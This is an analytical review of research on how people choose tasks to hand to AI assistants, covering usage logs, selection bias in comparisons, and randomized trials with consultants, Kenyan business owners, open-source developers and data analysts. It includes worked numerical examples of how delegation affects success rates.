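Managers made up 23 percent of the respondents in Anthropic's 2026 survey of Claude users, but management tasks made up only 4 percent of sessions. Anthropic infers that managers use Claude mostly for other tasks. The comparison is rough, because the survey over-represents frequent users and much of management happens in meetings. Still, the gap is what we would expect if managers asked Claude for information, such as the costs of three team layouts, and then chose between the options themselves. When Anthropic asked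 what AI would never be able to do, respondents most often mentioned judgment, awareness of context and reasoning about particular situations. People with at least 15 years of experience put the share of their work that AI could do about 10 percentage points lower than first-year workers did.

Anthropic's measures of prompts don't capture how much context people supply. One estimates the years of schooling needed to understand a prompt, which was more than 16 for academic papers and fewer than 10 for guidance and recipes. But an easily read detail like "she has given up alcohol" may be the most important fact in a request for a gift. Another measure counts exchanges. The median chat that produced a blog post or article took 13 rounds, while the median Claude Code session that produced one took a single prompt. Some of those rounds may have supplied missing background and others may only have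 fixed the wording, but the count doesn't distinguish between them.

People also leave many decisions to Claude on tasks they specify loosely. On a five-point scale of how much Claude decides for itself, calculations and translations scored lowest, while apps, games and presentations scored highest. This counts against a simple version of the claim, that people delegate only what they can define exactly. But a request for a game can be open-ended even when Claude has all the context it needs. The scores measure how much people delegate once they have asked; they don't measure how often people ask.

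Records from ChatGPT have similar limits. Chatterji and colleagues at OpenAI sorted messages by topic, by whether they were for work, and by whether the user wanted information, wanted something done or was expressing a feeling. *How People Use ChatGPT in Australia* (Ma, Gero and colleagues, 2026) applied the same scheme to 37,845 public conversations from April 2023 to July 2025. In most of them, the user asked the chatbot to do something, and writing was the most common topic. People often mentioned Australian laws, regulators or schools, so they supplied some local context when they needed to. But the labels don't record how difficult a task was or what facts were missing, and the users had agreed to share their chats in return for free access. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) notes that such public datasets lean towards casual use.

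Requests for advice about a tenancy and about a marathon could get the same label in these records, even if only the tenancy question depends on a long dispute with a landlord. The logs therefore neither support nor contradict the claim that people use AI less when context is missing. People still often asked for personal guidance, as they did in Anthropic's study of the subject. In the June data, guidance was the main output of 11 percent of conversations, and more than 80 percent of those were personal.

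### Newcomers and experienced users

Experienced users and newcomers bring different tasks to AI, which fits the German team's suggestion that people learn where it helps most. In February 2026, people who had joined Claude at least six months earlier used it for work 7 percentage points more than newer users did, and their prompts required more education to understand. The tasks with the most experienced users included AI research, revising manuscripts and raising money for a start-up. Those with the newest users included writing haikus, checking sports scores and suggesting food for a party.

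Experienced users' conversations were also about 5 percentage points more likely to succeed, as judged by Claude. The difference was 3 points when Anthropic compared people doing the same narrow kind of task, and 4 points when it also accounted for the model, country and purpose. Experienced users were less likely to hand over a whole task with one instruction and more likely to work through it in several steps.

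This is consistent with learning, but Anthropic compared different people rather than following the same people over time. Early users may have been programmers and researchers from the start, and people who got little from Claude may have left before they could count as experienced. Even if these users did learn from practice, they didn't clearly learn to stay with well-structured work, because raising money for a start-up depends heavily on context.

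Scientists' use of ChatGPT suggests that when a request needs more expertise, people stay more involved, often consulting the AI more than delegating to it. Liao, Shan and Chatterji (2026), in *Science at the Frontier*, analysed over half a million messages from 1,819 academic scientists. After about a third of requests, the scientists followed up to clarify, check or revise the answer. Within the same kind of task, they did so more often when the request required more scientific knowledge.

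### Has use moved towards harder work?

In Claude's chat product, the average task became slightly simpler between November 2025 and February 2026. The education needed to understand a prompt fell from 12.2 to 11.9 years, and the estimated time a person would need to do the task alone fell by about two minutes. Personal conversations rose from 35 to 42 percent of the total, while coursework fell from 19 to 12 percent, partly because students in some countries were on holiday. Ma and colleagues report that Chatterji and colleagues' ChatGPT data also suggested more use outside work.

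An average can fall even if every existing user moves to harder tasks. Suppose 100 existing users write prompts that need 13 years of schooling on average, and this rises to 13.2 a few months later. If 50 newcomers join at 10 years, and everyone writes the same number of prompts, the new average is about 12.1. Anthropic saw more sign-ups from casual users around February, so the decline could have happened without any user becoming less ambitious.

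Harder work was also moving out of the chat product. Between August 2025 and February 2026, the share of computing and mathematical tasks fell by 18 percent in chat and rose by 14 percent in the programming interface, where Claude Code had become a large part of the traffic. By June, Anthropic described sessions as increasingly made up of long tasks carried out by agents. Claude made more of the decisions in Claude Code than in chat for 26 of 31 kinds of output, and about two thirds of the overall difference came from people delegating more on the same tasks.

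Use therefore seems to have spread during this period both to everyday questions in chat and to larger, more loosely specified projects with agents. Neither shift is towards the middle of the inverted U. To find out whether individuals became more selective, researchers would have to follow the same accounts for a year or more and ask their owners, perhaps in a daily diary, which tasks they had done without AI.

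## Results on tasks that need contextual judgment

When people choose which tasks to bring to AI, comparing the work they did with it to the work they did without it can make a helpful tool look harmful.

### Why comparing users with non-users misleads

Suppose the staff of a company face 100 hard tasks and 100 easy ones. Without AI, they would succeed on 40 percent of the hard tasks and 90 percent of the easy ones. AI raises these rates to 60 and 95 percent. The staff use it on 80 of the hard tasks and 20 of the easy ones.

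| | Hard tasks that succeed | Easy tasks that succeed | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| With AI | 48 of 80 | 19 of 20 | 67% |
| Without AI | 8 of 20 | 72 of 80 | 80% |

The success rate was 13 percentage points lower for tasks done with AI than for tasks done without it, because most of the tasks people brought to AI were hard. AI helped on both easy and hard tasks. Of the 100 tasks done with AI, 67 succeeded; without AI, 50 would have, so AI raised their success rate by 17 points.

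The error can also make AI look more helpful than it is. If the staff had used it on 20 hard tasks and 80 easy ones, tasks done with AI would succeed 88 percent of the time and the others 50 percent. The gap would be 38 points, even though AI would have added only 8 successes across those 100 tasks. AI's benefit could be overstated in a similar way if people avoid it on difficult contextual tasks, because their failures on those tasks would all count as work done without AI.

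### What random assignment leaves out

Random assignment avoids this problem by giving both groups about the same mix of work. In the example, it would show the true gains of 20 points on hard tasks and 5 on easy ones.

But in selective delegation, people decide for themselves when to ask AI for help. Suppose they succeed on 70 percent of contextual tasks alone and 50 percent with AI, and would normally ask for help on one in ten. A trial that requires everyone to use AI on every task would show a 20-point drop in success. If the tasks they ask about are typical, their success rate would fall by only 2 points when they choose for themselves.

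A trial needs three groups to test whether people choose well when to ask AI for help: one that must use AI, one that must work without it, and one that is free to choose. Few trials have all three, so it matters how much choice participants had.

### Consultants with a spreadsheet and interviews

In the best-known trial, *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier* (2026), Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues randomly gave some of 758 Boston Consulting Group consultants access to GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model at the time. The journal version came out in March 2026, but the working paper dates from September 2023, according to Harvard Business School's *What a Landmark AI Study Tells Us About When to Trust* (2026), so the results are several model generations old.

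On tasks that suited GPT-4, such as developing ideas for a new shoe, Dell'Acqua and colleagues found that consultants with AI completed 12 percent more tasks, worked 25 percent faster and produced work of 40 percent higher quality. They also designed a task they expected GPT-4 to get wrong. Consultants had to advise the head of a clothing company on which of three brands to invest in, using a spreadsheet and notes from interviews with company insiders. The spreadsheet seemed complete, but the interviews contained details that changed what its figures meant.

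In the 2023 version, about 84 percent of the consultants without AI chose the right brand, compared with about 70 percent of those with GPT-4 and about 60 percent of those who also received a short training in how to prompt it. On average, AI lowered the success rate by 19 percentage points. Some later papers, including Yao's, describe this as 19 percent, but the drop relative to the consultants without AI is more than a fifth. Graders also rated AI users' written recommendations more highly, even when the users had chosen the wrong brand.

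According to the published abstract, reproduced in Tsinghua University's *Organization Science* (2026), AI can help with one task and harm performance on another "with a seemingly similar level of difficulty". This supports treating difficulty separately from the other features of a task. But the consultants' task wasn't strictly context-dependent, because everyone received the interview notes containing the deciding facts. It mainly tested whether people and GPT-4 could combine two kinds of evidence. A current model can read both files together, so we shouldn't expect the same loss today.

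The trial also can't show whether consultants would have asked for help with this task if they had been free to choose their tools. Many accepted a wrong answer from GPT-4. Random assignment had made the groups similar, so most of the people it misled would probably have found the right brand on their own.

### Business advice in Kenya

A trial in Kenya comes closer to how people ordinarily choose when to ask for help, because participants decided what to ask. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, a 2023 working paper, Otis, Clarke and colleagues followed 640 small business owners for about five months. They gave a random group access to a GPT-4 adviser that answered questions over WhatsApp, and gave the others a standard business guide.

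Access to the adviser made no clear difference on average. But owners whose businesses were doing well at the start did roughly 15 to 20 percent better with it, depending on the version of the paper, while those whose businesses were doing poorly did about 8 to 10 percent worse. The owners of the struggling businesses could have ignored the adviser, but their choices about when to ask and what to follow didn't keep them from doing worse.

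In an earlier version of their paper, Otis and colleagues thought that weaker owners did worse because they asked about harder problems. In a later version, they found little difference in the questions owners asked or the advice they received, and suggested that the gap came from which advice owners followed. Weaker owners more often acted on generic suggestions, such as cutting prices or advertising more, while stronger owners picked out ideas that suited their business.

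Whether a price cut makes sense depends on the owner's margins, rivals and customers, much of which a chatbot won't know unless the owner explains it, so the Kenyan trial tests contextual judgment better than the consultants' task does. However, the researchers randomized access to the adviser, but not which advice owners followed. Weaker owners may have followed generic suggestions because they lacked the money for anything else, and that lack of money could also explain their results.

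### Developers in code they knew well

Programmers who have worked on a project for years know many things about it that nobody has written down. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), the METR trial that found a slowdown, studied 16 such developers. On average, they had worked on their projects for five years, and the projects contained over a million lines of code.

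The developers listed real tasks they wanted to do, such as fixing bugs, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI on each task. They completed 136 tasks with AI allowed and 110 without. Most used Cursor, a code editor with an AI assistant, and Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet.

In METR's study, tasks took 19 percent longer when developers were allowed to use AI, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 2 to 39 percent. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of their time, and afterwards they still thought it had saved 20 percent. At these rates, a task that takes two hours without AI would take about 2 hours 23 minutes with AI allowed, but the developers would believe it had taken 1 hour 36 minutes.

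The unadjusted difference in average times was 34 percent. The tasks with AI allowed happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' forecasts, and the 19 percent figure adjusts for this.

Developers who were allowed to use AI could still work without it whenever they thought it wouldn't help. In the screen recordings that the researchers labelled, developers used no AI on about one in six of the tasks where it was allowed. Being allowed to use AI wouldn't slow down someone who used it only when it saved time. The slowdown therefore suggests that developers often used it on the wrong tasks, or kept using it after it had stopped helping.

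They may have had other reasons. Some said working with AI took less effort, so they could have been trading speed for ease. Others said the experiment had led them to use AI more than usual, but they slowed down about as much as those who reported normal use.

Several findings suggest that missing context contributed to the slowdown. Developers said that the AI didn't use important unwritten knowledge about the project. They slowed down more on tasks they knew well, and they accepted fewer than 44 percent of the AI's suggestions. But people also do familiar tasks faster without AI, which leaves less time for it to save. Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes and warn that they had too little data to be sure of any one. They also didn't vary how much background the AI received, which would test the missing-context explanation directly.

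In this trial, missing context would mostly lead to lost time rather than mistakes, because the projects had strict standards, other developers usually reviewed the changes, and the recorded time included making any corrections they asked for. A manager reorganising a team has no such reviewer, so the same gap in the AI's knowledge might lead to a worse decision.

### The tasks that developers withheld

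METR's second trial included 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* that the trial had problems because some developers refused to work without AI and those who did take part were selective about which tasks they submitted.

Between 30 and 50 percent of the developers told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 hours without. Another didn't finish any of the tasks that didn't allow AI. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made people less willing to do tedious work by hand.

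In a hypothetical case, a developer has 100 tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on 30 of them and makes no difference to the other 70, so it saves 15 percent of the total time. If the developer withholds 20 of the 30 tasks that AI speeds up, the trial covers only 80 tasks and finds a saving of about 6 percent. The estimate is too low even though the coin flip is fair, because the developer withheld those tasks before the flip.

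| Developers | Change in time with AI | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original trial, early 2025 | 19% longer | 2% to 39% longer |
| Same developers, later trial | 18% shorter | 38% shorter to 9% longer |
| New developers, later trial | 4% shorter | 15% shorter to 9% longer |

Both of the later intervals include no change. METR thinks the true savings are probably larger, because it was missing the keenest users and their most suitable tasks. Other problems could also distort the estimate. Some developers worked on something else while an AI agent ran, which made their hours hard to count, and some said they chose different kinds of task when they had agents.

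Estimates from chat logs can have the opposite bias. METR (2026) discusses an estimate from Claude transcripts that AI cut the time for a task by 80 percent, which implies that output would rise by around 17 percent. METR thinks this is probably too high. The savings come from particular requests to Claude, but the calculation applies them to the broader groups of tasks in O\*NET, which may include many that Claude would speed up less.

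METR hasn't yet replaced the early-2025 result with a reliable figure for current tools. Its latest pilot, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), compares two of Anthropic's models. People working with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with the older Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This is good evidence that newer models help more on that task, but the pilot doesn't compare either model with working without AI. The task was also well structured. Participants had to make a program run faster, and anyone could check the result by timing the program.

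### Confidence in work that looks finished

*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (Ma, Koedinger and colleagues, 2026) examined what people notice when an AI agent does most of a task. The participants were 20 designers, product managers, software engineers and data scientists at a large technology company. Each had 30 minutes to build a model predicting which employees will leave, with help from an agent running on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

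The instructions stated that the data didn't record which employees had left, so participants had to find a reasonable substitute and judge what it could show. On its own, the agent tended to reason in a circle. For example, it might count employees who send few messages as having left, then train a model to predict leaving from the number of messages. Such a model can be over 90 percent accurate, but only because it reproduces the agent's own rule.

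Of the 15 participants who got as far as training a model, 11 made this mistake and none of them noticed. Four of the 11 were relatively experienced in data science. Two participants used the agent to check its own work, and both ended up with complete notebooks without catching the mistake.

Before the task, participants answered four questions about their trust in AI and their comfort with delegating to it. People with higher scores were more confident in the result afterwards, with a rank correlation of 0.68, but their work wasn't significantly more valid or complete. The researchers could score only 17 notebooks for validity, so a correlation had to be about 0.48 or higher to be statistically significant, and they could easily have missed a moderate link. Still, people's confidence was strongly related to attitudes they had before they started, which makes it a poor guide to whether the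 work was right.

Participants who kept more of the decisions understood their work better but finished less of it. Those with a high understanding completed 30 percent of the required output on average, compared with 76 percent for the others. One designer had a complete notebook after two prompts but couldn't explain how the model worked. Participants may have had to choose between finishing and understanding because they had only half an hour. The original task, from a real job application, allowed several days.

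The study also casts doubt on surveys that ask people how they use AI. Seven of the 12 participants with less expertise were less involved in the work than they had said they usually were, and none were more involved. They weren't necessarily wrong about themselves, because they had been describing their normal work rather than an unfamiliar task. But someone who says they only consult AI may hand over much more when they don't know how to do the task.

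### Asking too much, asking too little and checking badly

People can get worse results on contextual tasks in three ways. They can ask AI for help when they would have done better alone, fail to ask when it would have helped, or ask with good reason but accept a bad answer.

METR's first trial is the strongest evidence that people ask AI for help when they shouldn't, at least if the aim is to save time. The developers were free to work alone but used AI more often than was good for their speed. Earlier research on simple tasks found the same kind of mistake, but it added only seconds, compared with over 20 minutes on a two-hour task in METR's trial. The consultants' results don't show that people ask too much, because the researchers decided who had AI.

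There is much less evidence that people lose by not asking AI for help. To measure that loss, researchers would need to know how tasks that people chose to do alone would have gone with AI. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a reanalysis of METR's second trial, gives a partial answer. It estimates that AI saved 6 percent of the time overall, but 12 percent on tasks that developers had expected it to shorten substantially. On the remaining tasks, it must have saved less than 6 percent. Developers would have lost little by skipping AI on those tasks, so their sense of where AI helps seems to have had some value. However, the estimate comes from the same flawed data and leaves out the tasks that developers withheld.

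One of Ma and colleagues' participants, a senior software engineer with little trust in AI, declined to have the agent write the analysis and scored zero for completeness. One person in a 30-minute session proves little, but the case illustrates how not delegating can hurt results more when someone lacks the skill to do the task alone.

Bad checking appears in more of the studies, and in more kinds of work. The consultants accepted wrong recommendations, Ma and colleagues' participants missed a circular model, and the weaker Kenyan owners seem to have followed advice that didn't suit their businesses. Yao cites a 2021 study by Jussupow and colleagues in which both novice physicians and experienced radiologists made more wrong diagnoses with wrong AI advice than with no advice. Yao also describes a later study in which physicians thought more critically when the AI disagreed with them than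 when it agreed. That extra scrutiny is a weak safeguard on contextual tasks, because an AI that has only the user's side of a story may well agree with it.

People also review work poorly without AI. Ma and colleagues gave participants a flawed analysis to review on their own. Most participants caught errors that were plain from the text, such as leaving an important group of people out of the analysis, but nobody noticed that the text described a negative relationship when the numbers showed almost none. AI may make this weakness more serious by producing finished-looking work faster than people can review it.

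Developers who use AI may look faster partly because they pass some of this checking to colleagues who know the project well enough to spot what the AI missed. *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm* (Chen and Stratton, 2026) used data from 718 firms and found that AI coding agents raised productivity in writing code, but that reviews became a bottleneck. Reviews took longer and involved more comments, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision.

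### Does holding back protect people?

Whether it pays to hold back depends on how often the AI is right and how well the person checks. Suppose someone gets 70 percent of a certain kind of decision right alone. With AI, they accept its answer unless they spot a mistake, in which case they make the decision themselves and are again right 70 percent of the time. If they never reject a correct answer,

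success with AI = *a* + (1 − *a*) × *c* × 0.7,

where *a* is the chance that the AI is right and *c* is the share of its mistakes that the person catches.

| Chance the AI is right | Success if they catch no mistakes | Success if they catch half |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 67.5% |
| 70% | 70% | 80.5% |
| 90% | 90% | 93.5% |

A person who never checks the AI's answers avoids a 20-point loss by not asking the weakest AI, but misses a 20-point gain if they still don't ask once the AI is right 90 percent of the time. For someone who catches half of the mistakes, asking becomes worthwhile once the AI is right about 54 percent of the time. People who check well therefore have less reason to avoid asking, as long as checking doesn't take too long.

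These numbers are invented. Accuracy on contextual tasks is hard to measure, but tests of complete jobs give a rough idea of progress. Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports how often AI agents complete freelance projects at least as well as a paid professional. The best agent did so on 2.5 percent of the projects when the benchmark came out, and Fable 5 has since reached 15.8 percent. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI. None met the standard Epoch expects of its employees, not even the two that lead Epoch's general index of AI capabilities.

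Handing over a whole job of this kind is therefore still likely to produce something worse than a good professional's work. But these tests measure delegation, and a person who only consults AI can benefit from one useful idea in a poor answer. A manager could reject an AI's entire plan for a reorganisation and still learn from it that two of the proposed teams would have the same deadline. A manager who refuses to ask probably loses out more with each new model, although none of these trials measured that loss directly.

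Delegating less to AI may also protect the skills people need to check its work. Yao cites a study of endoscopists, doctors who look for growths in the bowel. After they began using AI assistance, the share of unassisted examinations in which they found an adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 to 22.4 percent. The study compared results over time and was not a randomised trial, so other changes may have contributed to the fall.

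A three-month experiment with patent lawyers, also described by Yao, suggests that the risk depends on experience. Lawyers wrote better drafts with AI. When they later worked without it, senior lawyers who had used AI did better than a control group. Junior lawyers who had used it did no better on average, but had more good scores and more poor ones. The researchers think that AI helped some juniors learn faster but replaced learning for others. Junior lawyers could therefore benefit from doing some of the drafting alone, even when AI would write a better draft.
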